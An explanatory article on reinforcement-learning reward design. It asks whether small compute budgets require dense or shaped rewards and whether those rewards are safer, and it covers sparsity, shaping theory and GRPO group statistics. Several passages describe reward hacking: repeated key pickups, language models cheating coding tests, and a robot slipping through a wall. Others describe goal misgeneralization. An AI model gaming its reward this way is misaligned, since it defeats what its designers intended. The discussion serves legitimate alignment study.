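# Does limited compute force denser training rewards, and are denser rewards safer?

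## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule called the reward function turns what happened into a number, and training makes the actions that preceded high numbers more likely. A designer has to write the reward function. The simplest one rewards only final success. An untrained system can learn little from this because it almost never succeeds, so nearly all its scores are zero. Many designers therefore reward intermediate steps too. Does a shortage of computing power force them to? And does rewarding steps make the trained system safer, or does it hide the fact that the system has learned the wrong goal?

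### A robot, a key and a door

Farama's *Door Key* is a small grid-world task that researchers use as a standard test. A robot must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and reach the room behind. It has five useful actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object, and toggle the door. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed), so a robot that succeeds in half the allowed steps receives 0.55. A robot that fails receives 0, however close it came.

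An episode is one complete attempt, from the starting position to success or timeout. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The policy is typically a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters. The horizon is the number of decisions between the start of the episode and the reward. If the shortest route takes 40 moves, the horizon is at least 40, and far more if the robot wanders.

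*Door Key* has a sparse reward, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as one that is zero for almost all states and actions. A dense reward gives informative feedback at many steps of an episode. Designers often make a sparse reward denser by shaping it. They keep the task reward r and add a term F, based on their own beliefs about what progress looks like, so the robot trains on r + F. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) does this for the key-and-door task. Its shaped reward gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also adds 0.01 for each square the robot moves towards its current target and deducts the same amount for each square it moves away.

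Another pair of terms describes what a reward scores rather than how often it arrives. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the robot is in the room. A process reward scores the individual steps the robot took to get there. Process rewards are usually dense and outcome rewards are usually sparse, but the two distinctions are not the same. For example, a designer could reward the robot at the end of the episode according to how close it finished to the room. That reward carries more information than pass or fail, but it still depends only on the result and arrives once.

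### How training uses the reward

Most of the methods discussed here are policy-gradient methods. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes one of the earliest, REINFORCE. The robot runs an episode and adds up its rewards. For each action the robot took, the algorithm computes which small change to the parameters would make that action more probable in that situation, then changes the parameters in that direction in proportion to the episode's total reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that a negative total makes the actions less probable.

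The update can reinforce useless actions along with useful ones. If the robot spins on the spot twice, picks up the key and reaches the room, both the spins and the pickup become more probable. The update separates the two only over many episodes, including some in which the robot spins but fails.

Many current methods, especially for language models, score each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the robot tries eight times and succeeds once, for a reward of 1. The average is 0.125, so the successful attempt counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the parameters do not change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes such a run. The task was far too hard for the language model, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps, which used computation as usual without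 improving the model.

### Three things called sparsity

Researchers use "sparse" loosely. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes the literature for often confusing sparse rewards with delayed ones. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) defines a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode as delayed, not sparse. Under that definition, *Door Key* would no longer count as sparse. The term can refer to at least three separate quantities: the share of moves that are rewarded, the delay before a reward, and the chance of success.

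**Few rewarded transitions.** A transition is a move from one state to another by some action. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, draw a task as a graph in which every transition is an arrow, and define its reward density as

D = |E⁺| / |E|,

where E is the set of all arrows and E⁺ the set of arrows that pay more than the base reward, usually zero. A task has sparse rewards when D is above zero but far below one. The definition sets no threshold, but it does allow tasks to be ranked. In their worked example, a grid of 25 squares has 101 arrows, of which three lead into the exit and pay, so D = 3/101, or about 0.030.

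Molinghen and Lenaerts then show that this ranking can mislead. They disabled up to four unrewarded arrows on the same grid, which raised the density to at most 3/97, since three of the remaining arrows were still rewarded. But a robot moving at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often as the density rose, because the disabled moves had been useful. The change in density is too small to show how much density matters in general, but the counterexample is enough to show that a task's difficulty can't be judged from its density alone.

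**A long wait before reward.** The robot might earn its 0.2 for the key only some moves after picking it up. The same moves still pay, but the update now has to connect the payment to an action further back, past everything the robot did in between. In a second experiment Molinghen and Lenaerts trained a team of agents to cross laser beams, with a bonus the first time each agent crossed each beam. They delayed the bonus by zero to four steps and held the density constant. The shorter the delay, the better the policy. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, built a whole set of test tasks on the same separation: delay, density and the length of the action sequence that earns a reward each have their own dial. (Their density counts rewarded sequences and not single transitions, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.)

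The **success rate** is the chance that the current policy earns the sparse reward in one episode. Unlike density, it depends on the learner as well as the task. In the same building, with the same reward function, a trained robot might succeed nine times in ten and an untrained one once in a million. If the success rate is p, a group of N independent attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/1,000 and N = 16, that is about 1.6%, so more than 98% of groups provide no learning signal. This is why waiting for a rare success takes so much compute.

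*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) shows how much training can depend on the base model's success rate, meaning how often the model solves the task before reinforcement learning. It compared four training methods on a task the base model never solved, and all four failed. On an easier task, which the base model solved about 20% of the time, all four worked. Two of the methods were meant to provide dense feedback by continuing several times from each intermediate point and using the results to estimate that point's value. When no continuation succeeded, every estimate was zero, so the feedback could not distinguish better steps from worse ones.

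Exploration has to produce a first success, and the update then has to learn from it. According to the credit-assignment survey, the minimum share of successes that a method needs is a fundamental open question.

### What a budget consists of

The optimization budget is the number of attempts, the computation for each attempt, and the time available to the designer for training. What the policy already knows when reinforcement learning begins is a separate resource, because it came from earlier training. A robot that has handled keys before can succeed within a budget too small for a novice to succeed even once.

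Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between attempts and prior knowledge in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works, so after two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work than trying the key again. The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could set how often the models had seen a switch after two failures. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding only final success.

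When 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions in the training games showed the switch, 9 of 10 runs learned it, at least when attempts came in small groups. When 1 in 232 or fewer showed it, none of 90 runs did. But when the researchers multiplied the attempts by four or eight at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, so the earlier runs at that level had failed because they had too few attempts.

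The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won, computed before training, predicted which runs would succeed. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the switch. The researchers caution that this threshold is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe, but the principle behind it is more general. It also explains why the total number of attempts is a poor measure of budget. With 102,400 attempts, 1 run in 10 learned the switch when the attempts were divided into groups of 256, compared with 9 in 10 when they were divided into groups of 4 or 16.

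Using more computation per attempt can also reduce the number of attempts needed, within limits. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, the methods that scored intermediate points took roughly five times as long per round of training. One of them needed fewer rounds when the base model already succeeded sometimes, but the extra computation didn't help when the base model never succeeded.

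### The two claims

The first claim is that a smaller optimization budget requires a denser reward. An untrained robot will pick up the key by chance far more often than it will take the key, open the door and enter the room in one episode. If training is limited to a few thousand attempts, rewarding the robot for picking up the key gives the update more rewarded attempts to use.

"Requires" is too strong, because the claim fails wherever something else makes success achievable, such as a better starting policy or a curriculum, which orders training tasks to keep them within the learner's ability. For example, the designer could start the robot beside an open door and move it back as it improves, without changing the reward. Farama suggests curriculum learning or a curiosity bonus in its description of *Door Key*.

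The claim is worth testing only for dense rewards that give the agent useful information, because density alone does not make a reward helpful. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained five kinds of network with memory to cross a grid along an invisible path. With a reward for success only, and no exploration bonus, the networks succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. Adding a reward for progress along the path raised that to between 26% and 75%. Adding an equally dense reward for stepping back onto squares the agent already knew cut it to between 2% and 7%. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) also found large differences between rewards that were all fully dense.

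The second claim is that this pressure towards denser rewards makes the learned behaviour safer. If the designer rewards each step, the argument goes, the system has less freedom in how it reaches the result. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes this as the usual view and tested it on a small scale. It trained language models to write code, giving reward either only for passing every test or in part for each test passed. Models began to cheat slightly later under partial reward, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the final amount of cheating was nearly the same. This is evidence against the idea that finer-grained reward is enough to prevent cheating. It is weaker evidence about process rewards, because partial credit for tests still scores only the finished program.

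### Two ways to end up with the wrong behaviour

"Safer" covers at least two problems, and a denser reward may affect them differently. Both involve a proxy, which is something rewarded or pursued in place of the intended goal because it usually accompanies that goal.

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend, because the reward is flawed. Murphy's example is a soccer player that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The robot could do something similar with the key. Suppose the designer rewards the robot with 0.2 each time it picks up the key. A real robot with a gripper can put the key down and pick it up again, although *Door Key* lists its "drop" action as unused. Nine pickups would earn 1.8, more than the 1.6 for picking up the key once,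 unlocking the door and reaching the room.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds a related case in which the reward is reasonable but the environment is flawed. The robot finds a gap in a simulated wall and reaches the room without the key. The flaw could also be attributed to the reward, since it is given for arrival by any route. Rewarding intermediate steps helps here because the robot that goes through the wall receives 1 but misses the 0.6 for the key and door. The same shaped reward can therefore discourage one kind of gaming and encourage another.

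*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Adding rewards that change the ranking of policies therefore always leaves some room for gaming in principle, though whether training finds it is an empirical question.

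In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the training reward was correct, but the system still learned to pursue something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term only when the system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal and its behaviour in the new situation is consistent with a different goal. A robot that gets stuck in a corner because its camera is upside down does not qualify, since it has lost an ability and isn't pursuing any particular goal.

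*Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a case close to the running example. A corridor has seven positions, with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without, which is exactly what the designer wants. In training, the agent always starts near the key, so it already has the key by the time it passes the middle of the corridor. From there, it can walk towards the door and ignore whether it has the key. When the same agent starts beside the door, it tries to go through without the key. One could say that it wrongly "believes" it holds the key, not that it wants the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues' definition does not depend on which description is right, because it concerns behaviour and makes no assumption about what the system represents internally.

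Suppose the reward also includes a bonus of 0.2 for collecting the key. The agent that relies on its position collects the key in every training episode, so it earns the bonus every time. The denser reward therefore does not favor an agent that checks for the key over one that does not. Varying the starting position would, because the two agents would then earn different rewards.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes reward gaming, where the specification is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, where it is underspecified and several goals fit the training data equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two can occur together. Shaping makes this overlap more likely. A robot that earned a bonus for keys throughout training may still fetch the key first in a building where the door is open.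 *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that a flawed reward can also produce this pattern, when the designer's proxy works in training but fails elsewhere.

In practice, the problems appear at different times. Anyone watching the robot pick up and drop the key during training can see that the reward is at fault. The robot that ignores whether it has the key seems to work perfectly until someone starts it from the wrong end of the corridor.

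## What theory says a sparse reward costs

Suppose a robot has to make H choices in a row before it earns anything, and each choice is right with probability q. If a single wrong choice ruins the episode, the success rate is

p = q^H,

and the first success takes 1/q^H episodes on average. Turning this around, N episodes reach a horizon of about

H ≈ ln N / ln(1/q),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra step multiplies the cost by 1/q.

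If the robot guesses among four options at each step, q = 0.25. A million episodes then reach about 10 steps, and a trillion reach about 20. The reach also depends heavily on q. Raising q to 0.5 lets a million episodes reach about 20 steps, as many as a trillion reach at q = 0.25. If the robot is right 99% of the time at each step, a million episodes reach about 1,375 steps.

"Reach" is slightly too strong a word here, because 1/p episodes give only about a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about three times as many episodes. For a fixed number of episodes, requiring a 95% chance shortens the reachable horizon by less than one step at q = 0.25, but by about 109 steps at q = 0.99.

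Now suppose the designer rewards every correct step. The robot finds the first right choice after about four tries, keeps it and moves on to the second, so ten steps take about 40 tries instead of a million. Real training needs more than 40, because a neural network rarely learns a step from one reward. But the number of tries grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this result for a simplified language model. The model writes a response of H tokens (word fragments), choosing each from k options, and exactly one response is correct. In the worst case, training takes on the order of k^H reward queries with an outcome reward, and H × k with a process reward that reports after each token whether the response is still correct. For ten tokens and four options, these are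 again about a million and 40, ignoring factors that depend on the desired accuracy and on how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. They also prove that no algorithm restricted to outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the process reward is never wrong.

They ran the same comparison on a synthetic task with 128 tokens and 32 options for each token. For four of the 32 prompt types, the starting model had less than one chance in a trillion of giving the correct response. Training on about four million responses with outcome rewards left those four types at zero. The same amount of training with process rewards raised their average.

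### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, that only one path is correct, and that the robot cannot recover from a mistake. It also assumes undirected exploration, in which the robot guesses afresh in every episode and learns nothing from failure. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change the answer by orders of magnitude.

If 1,000 different sequences open the door, the success rate is up to 1,000 times higher, about the same gain as shortening the task by five steps at q = 0.25. Correlated mistakes also raise the success rate. Suppose q is 0.5 in half of the robot's episodes and 0 in the other half. The average is still 0.25, but the robot completes ten steps about once in 2,000 episodes instead of once in a million. Using a measured average for q can therefore make a task look much harder than it is.

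Directed exploration makes the largest difference. A 25-square grid with four moves allows about a million sequences of ten moves, but only 100 combinations of square and move. A robot that remembers where it has been can try all 100 without trying all the sequences. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does something similar when the only reward is a total at the end of the episode. It favours policies that could still be good given the evidence so far. The bound on the number of episodes it needs grows with the cube of the horizon, H³, and with a quantity called coverability, which is low when one well-chosen collection of experience could include everything that any policy is likely to encounter. On the grid, coverability is at most 100. Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 multiplies the bound on episodes by eight, whereas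 it multiplies the number of episodes needed by guessing by about a million.

In its general form, the algorithm behind this guarantee has to solve an optimization problem for which no efficient method is known, and the learner must be able to represent the correct values of states and actions. The algorithm also works only if the robot can recognize its situation. A robot can detect that it is holding the key even if nobody rewards it for that, so it can return to that point and explore further. For a language model, the state is usually the entire text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state, and coverability can be as large as the number of possible texts.

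### Early rewards and partial credit

In the ten-step example, the process reward arrives earlier than the outcome reward and also gives credit for partial success. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) isolate the effect of earlier arrival by comparing two versions of the same recorded data, one with the reward for each step and one with only the sum for each attempt. They prove that learning from the sums requires no more data, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

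The method fits a reward to every step so that the rewards in each attempt add up to its recorded total, then trains on those rewards. It can separate the contributions of early and late steps because many attempts pass through the same state by different routes. If two groups of attempts share their second half but have different totals, the difference must come from the first half.

This requires coverage, meaning that the data must include each state and action often enough compared with how often the policy of interest would visit them. Suppose a task has ten steps with four possible actions at each, earlier choices do not affect later states, and the data come from random guessing. A policy that always takes one particular action at a given step takes it four times as often as it appears in the data. If the theorem required coverage of whole sequences, the ratio would be 4^10, or about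 a million.

The result is consistent with the gap between 40 tries and a million, because it compares two versions of the data with the same total reward. If the robot learns at the end of an episode that its first three steps were right, it knows as much as it would from a score after each step, and it again needs about 40 tries. If it earns 1 only for complete success, splitting that reward over the steps gives nine zeros and a 1, which adds no information. The whole reduction in tries in this example comes from partial credit, so a designer who can give partial credit for the final result may not need to score each step.

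The theorem concerns only how much data an ideal method needs, and delay can still hurt practical methods, as it did in the laser-beam experiment described earlier. Jia and colleagues also note that in the usual token-by-token treatment of language models, each state contains all the text before it, so covering every state and action amounts to covering whole attempts, and the exponential factor can return. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe their own barrier as computational, not statistical, because even with a good learned model of the reward, finding a high-scoring response can take exponentially many queries.

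When a learner has to collect its own data, the timing of rewards can affect how many episodes it needs, even if the total reward stays the same. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task whose reward function has d unknown parameters. Known algorithms need a number of episodes roughly proportional to d² when they see a reward after each step, but any algorithm needs a number exponential in d when it sees only the total. The task is an artificial worst case, but it shows that the two kinds of feedback are not equivalent in general and that the difficulty can arise without a long horizon.

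A designer can also build step rewards out of outcome rewards, using the repeated continuations from intermediate points described earlier. One quantity that can be estimated this way is an action's advantage, which is how much the action raises the expected final reward compared with the policy's average behaviour in that state. Jia and colleagues prove that training on the exact advantage of any policy leads to the same best policy as training on the original reward. Training on the expected final reward itself, without subtracting the average, can lead to a worse policy.

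### What the starting policy has to supply

Coverage can also mean how often the starting policy already produces good attempts, and this second meaning matters more for language models. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that if the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of reward queries grows roughly with 1/α. The response's length has no separate effect, so a correct 1,000-token response that the model gives one time in 50 takes fewer reward queries to reinforce than a correct ten-token response that it gives one time in a million.

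The average success rate can understate how hard training will be. To bring the error below 5% across all prompts, training has to succeed on most of the prompts where the base model is weakest, so the number of queries needed depends on α at about the fifth percentile. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this value the likelihood quantile and prove that it can limit training with outcome rewards. In the worst case, outcome rewards need few queries to bring the model to roughly the error that its earlier training had already reached, but going further takes a number of queries exponential in the length of the response. A process reward requires less of the base model, which only has to give reasonable probability to each next correct token, given a correct beginning.

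In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) separate the number of answers that someone has to score from the number that the model has to generate, which the simple formula combines. They measure coverage by dividing the probability that the ideal trained policy gives an answer by the probability that the base model gives it, and taking the largest such ratio. This is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance.

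Active exploration can keep the number of scored answers small even when coverage is poor, but not the number of generated answers. In the proof, a single good answer is hidden among many, and the base model rarely produces it. An algorithm can either keep sampling until the answer appears or search blindly for parameter settings that make it likely, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of parameters. The theorem applies to training that changes only a final linear layer and penalizes moving far from the base model.

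Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It generates many answers but scores an answer only if it differs enough from those already scored. This helps when scoring takes a lot of resources, such as an expert's time. It helps much less when a program checks the answers with almost no compute and generating them uses most of the total. They show that, under a further assumption about the form of the best policy, exploring token by token can replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of single tokens. The saving resembles the one from a process reward, but it comes from how the algorithm explores.

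### When a group of attempts contains a signal

A success also has to produce an update. When training scores attempts against their group's average, a group in which every attempt succeeds teaches as little as one in which every attempt fails. For groups of G independent attempts, the chance of a useful, mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

*Knapsack RL* (2025) derives a related quantity, the average number of attempts until both a success and a failure have occurred. This average is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1.

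| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Average attempts until both results occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 1,000,000 |

The first column of results is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time also produces mixed groups only 0.8% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to choose which problems get full-strength updates. With groups of eight, at least 83.2% of groups are mixed when the success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8.

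*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that at low success rates, the chance of a mixed group is close to G × p. Larger groups are therefore more likely to be mixed, but each one uses more attempts, so the two effects roughly cancel. At p = 0.001, a budget of 80,000 attempts yields about 80 mixed groups with groups of 8, and about 71 with groups of 256, because some successes now share a group. Doubling the success rate, by contrast, nearly doubles the number of mixed groups without requiring more attempts.

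A rare success does not produce a weak update. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves this for methods that divide the scores by the group's standard deviation, including the widely used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). After this division, the squared scores in any mixed group, one with both successes and failures, add up to G − 1, where G is the group size. The total is the same whether one attempt in eight succeeded or four. The change in the parameters also depends on the responses, but by this measure the drawback of a sparse reward is that mixed groups are rare.

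When a hard problem is solved once in a small group of attempts, the group's average overstates the success rate. If the true rate is 0.001, one success in eight attempts gives an average of 0.125, so the method gives that success too little weight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) looked for this effect in two sets of mathematics problems. From each set, it took 50 problems that a small language model had solved exactly once in eight attempts, then used 128 attempts to estimate the true rate. The estimate was below one in eight for 24 problems in one set and 15 in the other. Since that is fewer than half of the 50 problems in each case, the counts are better evidence that small groups give noisy estimates than that the estimates are biased in one direction.

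A designer can respond by moving attempts between problems without changing the reward. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the waste from giving every question eight attempts. A hard question gets no correct answer, while an easy one would have produced both a correct and an incorrect answer in two to four attempts. *Knapsack RL* approximates the benefit of training on a problem with success rate p as p(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/3 and about 150 times smaller than that maximum at p = 0.001. Reallocation can therefore get considerably more training from the same budget when some success rates are low, but not when they are zero.

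### How long each attempt may run

Besides the number of attempts, the designer sets how long each one may be. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, combine this limit with the difficulty of the problem in one ratio:

ξ = L / E[T],

where L is the number of tokens allowed per attempt and E[T] is the average number that the base model needs to reach its first correct solution. A larger L helps, whereas a larger H in the earlier formula hurts, because H counts decisions that must all be right and L counts the room available for making them, including room to recover from mistakes.

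The theory has three regimes. When ξ is far below 1, the budget is deficient. Solutions within the limit are rare, and the number of attempts needed for a reliable improvement grows without bound as ξ approaches zero. When ξ is around 1, the budget is balanced, and the model learns most efficiently from its attempts. When ξ is far above 1, the budget is ample. The model still learns, but each update improves it less, and a reliable improvement takes more attempts.

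A special case in the paper treats a solution as a series of K insights that arrive at random times, so that the total time follows a gamma distribution. With K = 10, a model whose time limit equals its average solution time succeeds in about 54% of attempts. With half that limit, the success rate falls to about 3%, and with a tenth, to about one in nine million. Doubling the limit can therefore help far more than doubling the number of attempts, but only below the balanced regime.

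Wachi and colleagues assume that the base model's average solution time is finite, which excludes the hardest problems, those that the model sometimes never solves however long it runs. They also assume that solution times vary roughly in proportion to their average and that unusually early solutions are not vanishingly rare. In their theory, a correct solution earns more reward the earlier it arrives, so the reward still distinguishes between attempts when nearly all of them succeed. They leave as an open problem the yes-or-no reward usually used in practice, which depends only on whether the solution is correct.

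Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. They measured three language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. In the main example, the learning signal was negligible below ξ = 0.8, and the variance of the reward levelled off at a ratio of about 1.5 to 1.8. They then trained two of the models with different token limits for the same number of steps. Accuracy after training stayed very low at small ratios, rose steeply near 1 and gained little beyond about 1.5. Supervised training on worked solutions can also move a problem into the balanced regime without changing the reward, by shortening the time the model needs.

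### How much a yes-or-no reward can tell the learner

The same costs appear in terms of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If success has probability p, the result of an attempt carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.47 at p = 0.1 and about 0.011 at p = 0.001. For the ten-step task it is about 0.00002. Identifying one sequence among 4^10 takes 20 bits, and at 0.00002 bits per attempt that means about a million attempts, the same answer as before. A reward for a single step, with p = 0.25, carries about 0.81 bits, or 40,000 times as much.

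The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token provides up to 16 bits early in pretraining and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward, the model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it receives at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, pretraining provides on the order of a million times more information per token, and this ratio grows as tasks get longer.

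The comparison is worse at low success rates, where training may spend a long time. Suppose each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. Going from one in a million to one in ten then takes five stages, and in the first three, an attempt provides at most about a hundredth of a bit of information on average. The rare successes also arrive irregularly, so the updates are noisy.

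These figures are upper limits, as the essay makes clear. A model may not absorb all the information available in pretraining, and much of that information, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use. A finer-grained reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, but according to the essay, a model could probably extract no more than a few. The essay suggests that the shortage of information mainly limits breadth, so reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on but helps less with other tasks than pretraining does.

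Pretraining provides many bits, but most of them concern details of text that don't help with a given task, while the one bit at the end of a reinforcement learning attempt is about exactly that task. If a base model already has most of the necessary skill, a few relevant bits may be enough to bring it out, which would explain why a few hundred updates can improve a model so much on a narrow set of problems. This weakens the argument that reinforcement learning should barely work because it provides fewer bits than pretraining. When the success rate is near zero, however, even the relevant bits are missing. The same reasoning also suggests that reinforcement learning alone is a poor way to teach a model something that requires a lot of new information.

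A more speculative extension of this reply concerns bias and variance. More attempts average out variance, which is random error, but not bias, which is systematic error. A sparse reward for the true goal has high variance and no bias. A reward for intermediate steps usually has lower variance, but it introduces bias if the designer's idea of progress is slightly wrong. On this view, a biased reward is tolerable, and even helpful, at small scale, where random error is the main problem, but harmful at large scale, where computation can average out the random error and the bias remains.

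As an invented example, suppose training has to estimate how much better one action is than another. With the sparse reward, each attempt gives an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. With the step reward, each attempt gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a bias of 0.05. The mean squared error after averaging n attempts is 1/n for the sparse reward and 0.0025 + 0.01/n for the step reward. The step reward is more accurate until about 400 attempts, after which the sparse reward is.

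The arithmetic is standard, but whether large language models follow this pattern is an empirical question. The arithmetic supports a more defensible version of the claim that small compute budgets require dense rewards, which is that a slightly wrong dense reward can be the better choice when compute is limited, and more compute can reverse that. The trade-off disappears if the designer can add feedback without bias, as certain forms of reward shaping do.

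## Which reward is best for a limited learner

A designer can add rewards at every step without changing which policies are best, as long as the added term has a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified that form. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

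F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81.

This example uses the robot from the key-and-door task, simplified so that each stage needs only one move. The designer sets the potential to 0 at the start, 0.2 when the robot holds the key, 0.6 when the door is open and 0 when the episode ends.

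| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward F | F discounted to the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.180 |
| Open the door | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.306 |
| Enter the room | 0.6 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.486 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

The added rewards cancel because each potential counts once as a gain and once, a move later, as a loss. Over H moves, their discounted sum is

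γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0).

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends on where the robot starts and not on what it does. Every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal.

By the same arithmetic, the agent gains no added reward overall from repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. Picking it up adds 0.18, and dropping it on the next move subtracts 0.2, which discounting reduces to 0.18. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to added rewards that lack this form. They also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

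### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a learner with a small budget usually stops before it finds one. After 10,000 episodes, it can behave very differently under two rewards that have the same optimal policies. Shaping is useful because of this difference, but for the same reason, a designer can't use the theorem to choose a potential or to predict how good the policy will be when training ends.

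For many learners that estimate the value of each action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing their initial estimates. Wiewiora proved this in 2003, as Sorg recounts in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). A good initial estimate can speed up early learning a lot, but further experience gradually overwrites it.

The ideal potential for each state is the largest discounted total that the robot could still earn from there. With that potential, the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so a robot that looks one move ahead acts perfectly. But a designer who knew those values would not need to train the robot. In practice, designers guess the potential, for example from the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals reached.

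The cancellation also has a drawback for methods that score whole attempts. Suppose eight attempts start in the same state and all fail, and rewards are not discounted. Their shaped totals are equal, even if the robot opened the door in one attempt and never found the key in the others, so comparing them still gives no update. The designer could let failed attempts keep their last potential, so that the attempt in which the robot opened the door ends with 0.6. This restores the learning signal but breaks the guarantee, because a sure 0.6 would now be worth more than an even chance between entering the room and ending with nothing. Potential-based shaping therefore mainly helps learners that estimate values or plan ahead, and does little for the simplest policy-gradient methods.

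Bahrpeyma (2026) adds in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes a potential that stays fixed over time. In many current systems, the guidance changes during training, for instance because novelty wears off or a predictive model improves. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) write in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping anyway, and usually write added rewards by hand, which may be biased.

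### How much a good hint can save

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains the benefit of shaping through the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions a learner makes before it gets accurate feedback on them. With a short reward horizon, the learner can concentrate on a critical region, a subset of states where performing well is enough to perform well on the whole task. The paper gives an algorithm whose learning time grows polynomially with the size of that region and does not depend on the size of the whole environment. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) tests the idea on a grid world and a simulated two-legged walker, and finds that a shorter reward horizon led to faster learning in both.

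Gupta and colleagues measure the saving against a stronger baseline. They start with an algorithm that already explores systematically by giving a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Without information about where the reward is, even a good algorithm of this kind may have to visit every state at least once. The designer supplies a guess at each state's value and a factor β such that the true value is never more than β times the guess. The algorithm uses the guesses to shrink its exploration bonuses and cap its value estimates.

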